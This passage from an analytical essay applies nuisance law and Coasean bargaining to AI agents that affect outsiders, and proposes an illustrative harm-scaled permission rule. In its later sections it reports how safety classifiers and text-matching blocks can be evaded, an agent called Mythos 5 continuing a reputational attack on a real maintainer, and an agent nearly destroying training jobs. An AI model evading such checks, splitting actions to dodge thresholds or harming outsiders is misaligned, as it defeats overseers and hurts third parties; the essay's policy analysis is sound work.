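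Waymo's best argument was that the city's October 2023 permits expressly allowed charging 24 hours a day. It added that state law limits local interference with charging stations, and that the city had never produced evidence of noise above the legal standard. It also blamed one resident for deliberately causing about 15 percent of the reported congestion.

Judge Bradley Phillips granted a preliminary injunction on July 27, 2026, closing the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. until the trial. *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (City of Santa Monica, 2026) reports that he found a reasonable probability that the city would win. He also found that the residents would suffer more without the order than Waymo would with it, because Waymo could charge its cars by day and still offer rides at night. *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026)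 quotes his view that the attempts to reduce the disturbance had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance".

Waymo asked Phillips to suspend the order while it appealed. He refused on August 7, partly because the request relied on a statement from a marketing employee that appeared to be hearsay, as MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reports. A week later the appeal court temporarily paused the order before receiving the city's arguments, according to City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026). Waymo then resumed using the lots around the clock, as Santa Monica Lookout's *Waymo Can Operate Lots Overnight for Now* (2026) reports.

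In September, after both sides had made their arguments, the appeal court extended the pause on the injunction until the appeal ends, so Waymo need not obey it for now. *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) describes this as overturning the injunction, but the order it quotes only stays, or pauses, the injunction. The appeal court did not reject Phillips's findings, and the nuisance claim still has to go to trial.

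Phillips did not treat the permits as decisive, just as compliance with the regulator's requirements did not protect the plant in New Mexico. The appeal court may disagree. Waymo could not argue that the residents had come to the nuisance, because their homes were there before the cars.

Phillips limited the hours of operation, not the number of cars. This limit is rather crude, since ten quiet cars might have bothered nobody, but anyone can check the time to see whether Waymo is complying. The number of people on each side seems to have mattered little. Waymo provided more than 50,000 rides to or from Santa Monica in November 2025 alone, while at least 15 people had complained. The deciding factors were that the residents could not sleep and that most of the riders could still get a car.

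About twenty months passed between Waymo's first use of the lots and the injunction. The city attorney brought the case, so the residents did not have to pay for it themselves. People whose software an agent keeps breaking have no equivalent of the city attorney unless the platform or a regulator takes on that role.

### Stopping the activity or paying for it

Phillips could order a partial closure because Waymo could easily move its work to other hours. In Boomer v Atlantic Cement (1970), New York's highest court thought it could not do the same. Dust and vibration from the cement plant had damaged the claimants' neighbouring properties. The trial court put the permanent damage at $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people.

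Before *Boomer*, New York courts granted an injunction whenever the damage was substantial, however much the injunction cost the defendant. In a 1913 case they stopped a mill worth over $1 million from polluting a stream, although the farmer downstream was losing only $100 a year. The judges in *Boomer* abandoned that rule and granted an injunction that would end once the company paid the neighbours for their permanent loss.

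The court also considered giving the company 18 months to find a way to control its dust, as Judge Jasen wanted. The majority replied that better methods would depend on research across the cement industry, which one company could not control, and that the threat of closure would push the company to pay the neighbours far more than they had lost. Jasen objected that the court was in effect licensing the company to go on doing wrong, and that the company would have little reason to reduce the dust once it had paid.

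The comparison between $185,000 and $45 million was also somewhat unfair, because the smaller figure covered only the losses of the people who had sued, and others nearby were presumably breathing the same dust. Harm from an agent could easily be undercounted in the same way, because the users who notice a fault and complain may be a small share of those it affects.

English judges have traditionally been more reluctant to let a defendant pay to continue the nuisance. Under *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting* (1895), a court would normally award damages instead of an injunction only if the injury was small, a modest sum could make up for it, and an injunction would be oppressive. In *Coventry v Lawrence*, the speedway case, the UK Supreme Court told judges to apply this test less mechanically. The claimant is still entitled to an injunction unless the defendant shows why money should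 be enough.

Calabresi and Melamed's 1972 article provides a way to compare these outcomes. It separates the question of who holds the right from the question of how the law protects it. A neighbour with an injunction can name any price for giving it up, or refuse to sell. A neighbour who can get only damages has to accept the price that a court sets. The polluter's right can have either kind of protection too:

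| Who holds the right | Who sets the price | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Neighbour | The activity stops unless the neighbour agrees to sell | Sturges v Bridgman |
| Neighbour | Court | The activity continues if the polluter pays damages | Boomer v Atlantic Cement |
| Polluter | Polluter | The activity continues unless the neighbour buys the polluter out | Robinson v Kilvert |
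| Polluter | Court | The neighbour can stop the activity by compensating the polluter | Spur v Del Webb |

Calabresi and Melamed favoured letting a court set the price when the parties would find it hard to agree on one, for example because there are too many of them. But the court may get the price wrong. A judge can estimate what an hour without a booking system costs a restaurant, but pricing ten years of somebody's family photographs is much harder, so an agent's principal should not be able to delete them and pay afterwards.

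"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" describes rights that nobody may sell, often because a sale would hurt other people. For example, a patient should not be able to accept £50 to let an AI agent change their medication record without review, because doctors who don't know about the deal will rely on that record.

An injunction is usually less drastic for software than it was for the cement plant. A court or platform could order an agent to run only at night, send half as many messages or leave one file alone, without forcing its principal to dismiss 300 workers. That makes it harder to justify letting the principal pay to carry on. It would be easier to justify if thousands of businesses had come to depend on the agent, because stopping it could then cause more disruption than the original fault.

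### Letting agents negotiate

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that courts often matter less than people think, because the parties can trade whatever rights the court gives them. One of his examples was *Sturges v Bridgman*. Suppose the confectioner gained £60 a year from keeping his mortars against the wall, and the noise cost the doctor £40 a year. If the doctor wins the right to silence, the confectioner can offer him £50 a year to give it up, and both are better off. If the confectioner wins, the doctor would pay at most £40 a year for silence, which is less than the confectioner would lose by agreeing. The noise continues under either ruling, and the only difference is whether the confectioner has to pay the doctor.

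Coase also treated the harm as reciprocal. Open Casebook illustrates this with a smoky factory beside a home. The smoke interferes with the homeowner's enjoyment of the home, but an order to stop it interferes with the factory owner's plans. The rule that people must not use their property to injure others does not resolve the conflict, because applying it requires already knowing who has the right.

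Coase knew that bargaining usually takes work, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could do most of this work. Each person's agent would negotiate for them based on their preferences, so neighbours could settle many small conflicts that are now left to blanket rules or not addressed at all.

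Agents could make negotiation much cheaper. Suppose a principal gains £3,000 a year by letting its agent restart a shared service every night, and each of the 1,000 users loses £2 a year. The users lose £2,000 in total, so the principal could compensate them all and still gain £1,000. But if reaching an agreement with each user costs £5 in staff time, the negotiations cost £5,000 and nobody will start them. If agents cut the cost per user to 5 pence, the total falls to £50. The principal could then pay every user £2.50, cover the negotiations and keep £450.

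This works only if all 1,000 users accept. Once 999 have agreed to £2.50, the last user can demand up to about £450 for a £2 loss, because the principal gets nothing unless that user signs. Everyone's agent can work this out, so each has a reason to wait until the others have signed. Faster negotiation does not remove the problem, and agents that can wait indefinitely could make it worse.

The users could agree in advance that a deal binds everyone once 90 percent accept it. One person could no longer block a deal, but up to 100 people would have to take a price they had refused. That seems acceptable for a restart that costs them £2, but it would be harder to defend for a change that might stop some of their businesses from operating.

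Differences in wealth cause another problem. A tenant behind on the rent might let a robotaxi company run cars under the window all night for $20, while a homeowner on a richer street would want $500. Both prices would be voluntary, but the company would send its cars to the poorer street. If the company started with the right to make the noise, the tenant would have to pay for quiet and might not be able to afford any. Coase's result that the ruling decides only who pays assumes that the payment doesn't change what people are willing to buy or sell. That assumption is more realistic for two professionals in Wimpole Street than for this tenant. Someone with a better agent might also get a better price for the same loss.

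Other people would never reach the negotiation. For example, agents acting for developers whose software depends on Log4j through several other packages could hardly negotiate over a change to it unless somebody had told them it mattered. The principal has little incentive to tell them, since each new person it finds is another person to pay. A requirement to announce changes publicly would help, and personal agents could read thousands of announcements a day. But it would not help people whose data is in a system they have never heard of.

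The Santa Monica dispute also suggests that the cost of negotiating is not always the main obstacle to a deal. The city and Waymo each knew whom to negotiate with, had lawyers and went through what the city calls extensive mediation, but they did not reach a deal. They disagreed about who held the right to the night hours, because Waymo thought its permits had already granted it. Coase's argument works best when it is clear from the start who holds the right, and in nuisance law that is often unclear until after the trial.

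Even then, people may refuse to trade. In a study published in 1999, the American law professor Ward Farnsworth interviewed lawyers from twenty nuisance cases and found no bargaining after judgment in any of them. The parties often disliked each other by then, and many did not see the right as something to sell. AI agents might keep the negotiation polite, but an agent that faithfully represents someone who hates their neighbour will still refuse the offer.

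A deal can also stop working when new people arrive. Open Casebook mentions a solution from land law, where neighbours can create a servitude, an arrangement that also binds later owners. A thousand users who accept £2.50 each cannot bind someone who signs up next month unless the platform puts the arrangement in its terms.

Krier's idea seems most promising for small, repeated conflicts between parties who know about each other and could undo a bad deal. For instance, two companies' agents could agree which of them updates a shared database at midnight and which waits until 1 a.m.

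### Refusing in advance

Some people would rather keep agents out than negotiate with them. Website owners have had a simple way to ask for this since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a text file called robots.txt. The file lists the pages each crawler should avoid, so a newspaper can allow a search engine's crawler but ask one that collects text for training AI to stay away.

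A robots.txt file works only on crawlers whose operators choose to obey it. The Internet Engineering Task Force made the format a formal standard in 2022, and the standard states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. The standard also has no way to set a limit, such as one request a second, so a site owner who would accept a little traffic can only allow crawling or refuse it.

AI agents have exposed another gap, because the standard was written for crawlers that visit pages on their own schedule. According to Google's documentation, its tools generally ignore the file when they fetch a page because a user asked for it. The reasoning is that the user could have opened the page in a browser, which is fair for one page but less convincing when one request leads an agent to open 400 pages in a minute.

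Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing over a similar point in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop for its user. In a letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to keep Comet's agents out of Amazon's store, stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal hacking law) and a similar California law.

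On March 9, 2026, Amazon won a court order requiring Perplexity to stop using agents in Amazon's systems and to destroy the data the agents had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeals court suspended the order before it could have much effect and set it aside on August 4.

Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explained that Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The hacking law applies to whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer, and the court held that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers guilty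 of a crime for helping Perplexity.

The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court found this too abstract and noted that customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Most of the security risks that Amazon's expert described did not involve shopping websites. A nuisance claim based on the same evidence would probably have failed too, because nuisance requires substantial interference.

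Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the decision concerns agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent that contacted Amazon entirely from its developer's servers might be treated differently. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

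Amazon asked the full appeal court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court.

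By then Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, although Meta had said that Muse cannot see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that this broke the conditions they had agreed to. Those conditions bind the customers, so they are the easiest for Amazon to act against, even if its objection is really to Meta.

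A right to refuse agents is of little use unless agents must identify themselves, because a site has to know which visitors are agents. The case centred on Perplexity's decision not to send the short piece of text by which a browser can announce that an agent is in use. Amazon could have used that text to block the Assistant automatically. Instead, its staff had to spend many hours building tools to detect the Assistant.

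### Asking a regulator to refuse

Landowners have less power over drones than Amazon has over visitors to its store. In United States v Causby (1946), a chicken farmer near a military airfield won compensation because bombers flew so low over his land that many of his chickens died. But the Supreme Court rejected the old idea that landowners own all the air above their land, because every cross-country flight could then lead to countless lawsuits.

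In May 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a way for owners to request a restriction on drones over their sites. Congress had told it in 2016 to create one. Only owners of permanent sites that count as critical infrastructure, such as certain power stations and chemical plants, could apply. They would have to describe the drone flights already taking place, what could go wrong and what they had done to protect the site, such as restricting access on the ground.

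If the site qualified, the FAA would publish the request and give the public at least 30 days to comment before deciding. Even if the FAA approved the restriction, some operators that already meet federal safety requirements could still fly through, as long as they broadcast their drones' identity, took the quickest practicable route and notified the site. At the most sensitive sites, a drone operator would need permission from both the responsible government agency and the FAA. Neither kind of restriction would authorise an owner to jam a drone or bring it down.

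The FAA estimates that if more than 9,000 sites obtained restrictions, the total cost would be $21 million to $31 million a year, including the government's costs. That is roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site, a small expense for a refinery. The owner of a small house with a drone outside the bedroom window could not apply, however much they were willing to pay.

The proposal is slow, but it makes the owner give reasons that others can challenge. Amazon did not need anyone's approval to block Muse, and some of its reasons may have been commercial. Amazon sells its own AI shopping products, and Perplexity described the lawsuit as an attempt to suppress a competitor. An owner can usually refuse a visitor for selfish reasons, but the refusal matters more when millions of people use the owner's store.

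### One owner or the whole neighbourhood

The residents of Broadway could not have solved their problem the way Amazon did. They did not own the lots or the alley, and closing their windows did not stop the beeping. They needed a limit that applied to the whole neighbourhood, and only the city or a court could impose one.

One owner's refusal works when the agent's effect on that owner can be separated from its effect on everyone else. Someone who does not want an agent's messages can opt out without affecting the other recipients. A company can refuse to let an agent change the company's copy of a program while others accept the changes. Such cases do not need a vote, and whoever refuses should not have to prove harm.

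It works badly for anything people share. If an agent rewrites the front page of a forum, one member cannot keep the old page while the rest see the new one. Giving every member a veto would bring back the holdout who wants £450, and would let one person block a change that 299 others want. Letting the majority decide would be quicker, but a majority may vote for a page that a few members cannot use, such as one that a blind member's screen reader cannot read.

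Private refusals can also move an agent's activity instead of reducing it. If the largest websites block an agent, it may send the same number of requests to smaller ones that don't know how to block it. Waymo's cars also had to charge somewhere, and an order covering two lots on Broadway did not protect people living beside a third. A citywide limit would avoid this problem, but it would also apply to industrial streets where no one's sleep would be disturbed.

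## A permission rule that counts outsiders

A city can spend months deciding whether cars may charge beside homes at night. An agent may need to know several times a minute whether an action is allowed, so in practice its developer and principal set its limits in advance. As of late 2026, those limits depend heavily on the kind of action and hardly at all on how many outsiders it will affect.

### How developers set permissions now

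The most detailed published permission settings are for agents that write software. OpenAI describes two layers of control for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox, or restricted environment, determines which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. An approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval, such as before leaving the sandbox. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own setup, in which Codex can contact expected websites, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot contact blocked ones.

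Google's tools work similarly. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox whose owner can list the internet addresses an agent may reach. Google's *Manage agent permissions* says that when users of its programming tool Android Studio let the agent write files, they also authorise the related smaller tools. Google's *Hooks* shows developers how to run their own check just before an agent executes a command. A company could use such a check to look up how many people a release would reach, though Google's examples concern security and record-keeping.

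*Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all checks.

The classifier's default list of blocked actions accounts for outsiders by category of action. The list includes releasing software to its users, modifying shared infrastructure, and running a command on a shared group of computers that would also affect other users' jobs. It treats a release to three colleagues the same as a release to three million customers. The agent may also upload ordinary changes to the main copy of its project without asking, however many people build their own software from that copy. When the classifier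 blocks an action, the user can often lift the block by naming that exact action, and nobody has to consult the people who will bear the consequences.

Codex has a similar reviewer, a separate agent that considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact of a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI says the reviewer is meant to prevent serious or irreversible harm to "the user or organization". OpenAI also says it should block sending private data to untrusted destinations, which protects some outsiders because the data may be about them.

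Developers mostly publish modes like these rather than numbered levels of autonomy. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels and shifts liability from the user to the developer as the user's control shrinks. The levels may be a sensible way to assign liability, but they are a poor guide to how many people an agent could affect. An agent at the highest level could be sorting one person's holiday photographs, while a closely supervised agent at the second level sends a message to a million people.

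### What the developers tell their models about outsiders

Developers also train their models to consider other people. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, its family of AI models. It lists factors that should affect how much weight Claude gives to a possible harm, including "how many people are affected", how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, whether the people at risk consented and how vulnerable they are. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* also includes scale and affected populations among the factors in the company's own decisions.

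These are most of the factors in the drone formula, but the constitution doesn't multiply them or set a threshold, so Claude has to weigh them against the benefits of acting. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect other people. They generally prefer judgement to strict rules, which they reserve for cases where errors would be very serious, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

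The constitution's seven absolute prohibitions mostly concern enormous harms, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, so they would not have protected Scott Shambaugh from the attack on his reputation. Its honesty standard is more useful for a lone victim. It says Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, and it treats this rule as close to absolute. Inventing several people to pressure one maintainer would break this rule.

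The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with its user (OpenAI, 2025). The scope covers what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. It must also include a time at which the agent stops, and the same limits bind any agents it delegates work to. Within that scope, the agent should choose methods that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users". The number of non-users is not a factor in these instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the principles for agents.

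The Model Spec instructs OpenAI models to act as if their side effects will be real, even when they are probably in a simulation, unless someone has told them otherwise. This is directly relevant to the AISI exercise, in which Mythos 5 called real people "personas". It is a good rule for outsiders, because a model that mistakes simulated people for real ones usually just takes an unnecessary precaution.

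The Model Spec also suggests recording the agreed scope in a form that a platform can enforce, with fields for the tools allowed, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. That maximum covers only the cost to the user, but the record could also include a field for the burden on everyone else.

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration with arbitrary thresholds, not an existing standard. It uses the same multiplication as the drone formula:

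expected harm = p × h × N

Here p is the chance that the action fails, h is the harm to each person if it does, and N is the number of exposed people who have not consented. Below 0.1 hours of expected harm, the agent may act alone. From 0.1 to 10 hours, a reviewer must approve the action. Above 10 hours, the agent or its principal must redesign it.

The rule also limits each outsider's expected loss from a single principal's agents to one hour a year. It forbids certain acts, such as deceiving outsiders, whatever the score.

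Suppose an agent wants to release a software update that has a 0.001 chance of failing, and a failure would cost each user two hours:

| Users exposed | Expected harm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 hours | The agent acts alone |
| 200 | 0.4 hours | A reviewer must approve |
| 500 | 1 hour | A reviewer must approve |
| 50,000 | 100 hours | The update needs a redesign |

With these figures, the agent needs a reviewer from 50 users upwards and a redesign above 5,000.

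The yearly cap protects the person in the first row. She loses an expected seven seconds to each update, so no single update would need review. But if the agent releases ten updates a day, she reaches the one-hour cap after 50 days, and the agent then needs her consent or a safer way of working. She would reach the cap on the same day if she were one of 50,000 users.

A redesign can keep the update and lower its expected harm. If the principal added a way to undo a faulty update within six minutes, each user would lose 0.1 hours instead of two, and the expected harm for 50,000 users would fall to 5 hours. The principal could instead release the update to 500 users first, which would lower the expected harm of the first stage to 1 hour and move that stage into the reviewer's band. If all 500 had volunteered to test early versions, N would be zero and the agent could start without a reviewer,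 provided the volunteers knew what they were agreeing to.

The remaining 49,500 users need a separate calculation. Suppose any fault would affect everyone alike, and the first stage has a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that a fault reaches the second stage is 0.001 × 0.05, and the expected harm at that stage is 4.95 hours. The expected harm from the whole release is about 6 hours, so a reviewer can approve it. If the first stage would expose only 90 percent of faults, the total is 10.9 hours, which is slightly too much to approve.

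Staging is much weaker against a fault that affects one user in a thousand at random. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 500 users would encounter it, in which case the principal would extend the release to everybody else.

### Splitting an action to stay under the limit

A principal could abuse the same idea by having its agent release the update to 1,250 groups of 40 users, a minute apart. Each release would have an expected harm of 0.08 hours and need no approval, but the total would still be 100 hours.

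The best reply is to add together a month's changes, as with a plain headcount, and to give credit for stages only when each stage waits for the previous one's results, since releases a minute apart leave no time to learn anything. The Model Spec's requirement that sub-agents share one scope would help stop a principal from gaining a fresh allowance by delegating. Claude Code's classifier can see earlier commands in a session, but it reviews actions one at a time, so another part of the system would have to keep the running total.

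The drawback of a monthly total is that a principal whose agent used up its allowance on forty trivial changes would need a reviewer for the forty-first, even if that one were harmless. This seems tolerable, because a reviewer can approve a harmless change quickly. The total also gives the principal a reason to combine trivial changes into one release, which most users would probably prefer. It covers only one principal, so a program that many principals' agents change would still need a shared allowance.

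### Jumps at the thresholds

With 49 users, the update's score is 0.098 hours and the agent acts alone, but with 51 the score is 0.102 and someone has to stop work to review it. A principal in a hurry would have a reason to leave two people out of the count, like a manufacturer designing a drone to weigh just under 250 grams.

Random checks would avoid this sharp cutoff. The chance of review could rise steadily from zero at 0.05 hours to certainty at 0.15. The update would then face a 48 percent chance of review with 49 users and a 52 percent chance with 51, so an agent would gain very little by removing two people from the count. The platform would have to keep the result of each draw, or an agent could resubmit the same update until it escaped review.

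Random checks make the rule harder to predict, and predictability is one of the main advantages of having a rule. A fixed threshold is probably better for a small project whose maintainers know one another. Random checks make more sense on a large platform, where thousands of principals can learn exactly what a fixed threshold is.

### Guesses presented as numbers

The calculation depends on an estimated failure rate of 0.001. If an agent has made 100 similar updates without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Supporting a figure of 0.001 would take roughly 3,000 updates without a failure. At 3 percent, the expected harm from the update for 200 users rises from 0.4 hours to 12, and the update needs a redesign rather than just a reviewer.

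The two hours are also a guess. Most users might lose ten minutes while a few lose a week, which an average wouldn't show. Harms such as embarrassment or a leaked address are hard to express in hours.

One reply is that the three bands are wide, so the rule needs only a rough estimate of the harm. The true figure would have to be 25 times the estimated 0.4 hours before the action belonged in the redesign band. A principal who cannot make even a rough estimate has learned something useful about the update.

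Taking p from the platform's records of similar updates, rather than from the agent proposing the update, would also help. An agent without a record could start at a cautious 3 percent. It could then update one user's software without a reviewer, at 0.06 hours, but would need one to update two users' software. The platform could lower the figure as the agent's successful updates accumulated. A reviewer should see the whole range, such as 0.4 to 12 hours, so that an estimate based on few updates doesn't look precise.

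None of this works well for rare disasters or new kinds of action, where there may be no relevant record. A reviewer who understands the program should decide those cases, and the form should show "unknown" instead of a number.

### When nearly everything online reaches many people

Suppose an agent corrects the spelling in an encyclopedia article with 100,000 readers. If the correction has a 1 percent chance of introducing a mistake that would waste 36 seconds of each reader's time, the expected harm is 10 hours. If the article had slightly more readers, the rule would require a redesign. Such a rule would stop most useful work on public websites.

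One reply comes from nuisance law, which requires a claimant to show that an interference was substantial. The rule could likewise ignore any loss of less than a minute that people can easily put right, so the spelling correction would score zero. But this exemption would also ignore a loss of 50 seconds for each of ten million people, which adds up to nearly 139,000 hours, so it needs an upper limit on the total loss it can excuse. Another way to let spelling corrections through would be to label an encyclopedia as a place where they are ordinary, in the manner of the locality rule.

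Counting the people affected can also loosen permissions. Under Claude Code's default settings, releasing a program to three colleagues needs the user's approval because it counts as a production release. Under the illustrative rule, the expected harm is 0.006 hours, so the agent could release the program without approval.

Excessive restriction would also make the reviews worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

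If reviewers catch only 5 percent of faults, requiring their approval reduces an expected harm of 0.4 hours to 0.38. A rule that sends every edit on a popular site to a person would therefore require many approvals but prevent very little harm. The Model Spec similarly warns against getting users into the habit of confirming every request.

Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Users may find more to dislike in a plan, so the difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. Still, a reviewer who sees the whole release, along with the number of users and how to undo it, is more likely to notice a problem than one who sees forty separate commands.

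### The cost of blocking useful work

The most serious objection is that benefits also grow with the number of people affected. Suppose the update would also save each of the 50,000 users 36 seconds a day, or 500 hours a day in total. A redesign that delayed the update by one day would lose those 500 hours, which is five times the expected harm the redesign was meant to prevent. Askell and colleagues make the general point that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

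In this example, the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. Each faces a one-time expected loss of 0.002 hours and gains 0.01 hours every day. That is a good exchange for one user or for 50,000, so the number of users doesn't determine whether the update is worth releasing.

The best argument for counting people is that their number affects how much checking is worthwhile. As more people are affected, a review can prevent more harm but takes about the same time. It might take half an hour whether the update reaches one person or 50,000, yet it could prevent at most seven seconds of expected loss for one person and up to 100 hours for 50,000.

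Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how long it delays the release. Suppose a reviewer would catch 90 percent of faults but hold up the release for 2.4 hours. The review would save each user an expected 0.0018 hours, but each would lose 0.001 hours of benefit to the delay, for a net gain of 0.0008 hours. With more than 625 users, the total gain would exceed the half hour the reviewer spends. If the release had to wait a full day, each user would lose 0.01 hours of benefit, which is more than the review could save, so adding users would increase the net loss.

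The rule should therefore treat slow and fast checks differently. A large release should have a reviewer who is available quickly, but an urgent security fix may need to go out before anyone reviews it. In that case, the agent should have a tested way to undo the fix, and a person should review the fix immediately after it goes out. Principals would be tempted to call everything urgent, so the platform should later check some of those claims and withdraw the option to skip prior review from anyone who misuses it.

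Benefits should offset harm only when the same people receive both and the harm would be accidental. Otherwise, a penny gained by each of a million users could again outweigh the harm to the maintainer whom the agent bullied.

### Who applies the rule

An agent could apply the rule itself, as part of the judgement the constitution describes. It often has information that a platform lacks, such as that another department's payroll program reads the file it is about to change. But it is also trying to finish the task, and in the AISI replays, Mythos 5 continued its attack after learning that the maintainer was a real person. A plain prohibition worked much better in those replays, though not every time.

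Some evidence supports separate checks. In the experiment with paid testers, Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked on an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake. A maintainer reviewing a release of their own program would probably do better. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas harm to outsiders is often hard to see in a command. The result is good evidence against relying on routine approval prompts, but weaker evidence that a classifier can recognise effects on strangers.

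Anthropic also describes an internal case in which the agent itself was about to do the damage. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of AI chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. But in a test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12 percent of attacks designed to get past it at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

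Fixed rules in ordinary software are more dependable for actions that someone can describe exactly. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may lose track of an instruction such as "don't push" when it shortens a long conversation, and recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee use a rule that blocks the command. These rules can still miss a command, because they match its text and an agent can sometimes write the same command another way. A sandbox without network access avoids that problem, unless the agent escapes the sandbox.

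A sensible division of labor would have the platform supply N and apply the thresholds. The agent could raise the score when it noticed a risk the platform had missed, but could never lower it, even if it decided that the users were simulated.

The remaining difficulty is that the principal usually controls the settings. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks. A principal may reasonably accept the risk of skipping checks for their own files, but they are also accepting it for everyone who uses their software.

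A limit that protects outsiders is therefore better placed in the service that receives the action. A public collection of software packages could hold any release that would reach more than 50 users until a maintainer approved it, and the agent's principal could not switch that off. The collection would also receive releases from every developer's agents. Its operators would know less than the principal about how much damage a fault could do, and they could not always tell an agent's release from a person's. Applying the limit to people's releases too would solve the second problem but would make more work for careful human maintainers.
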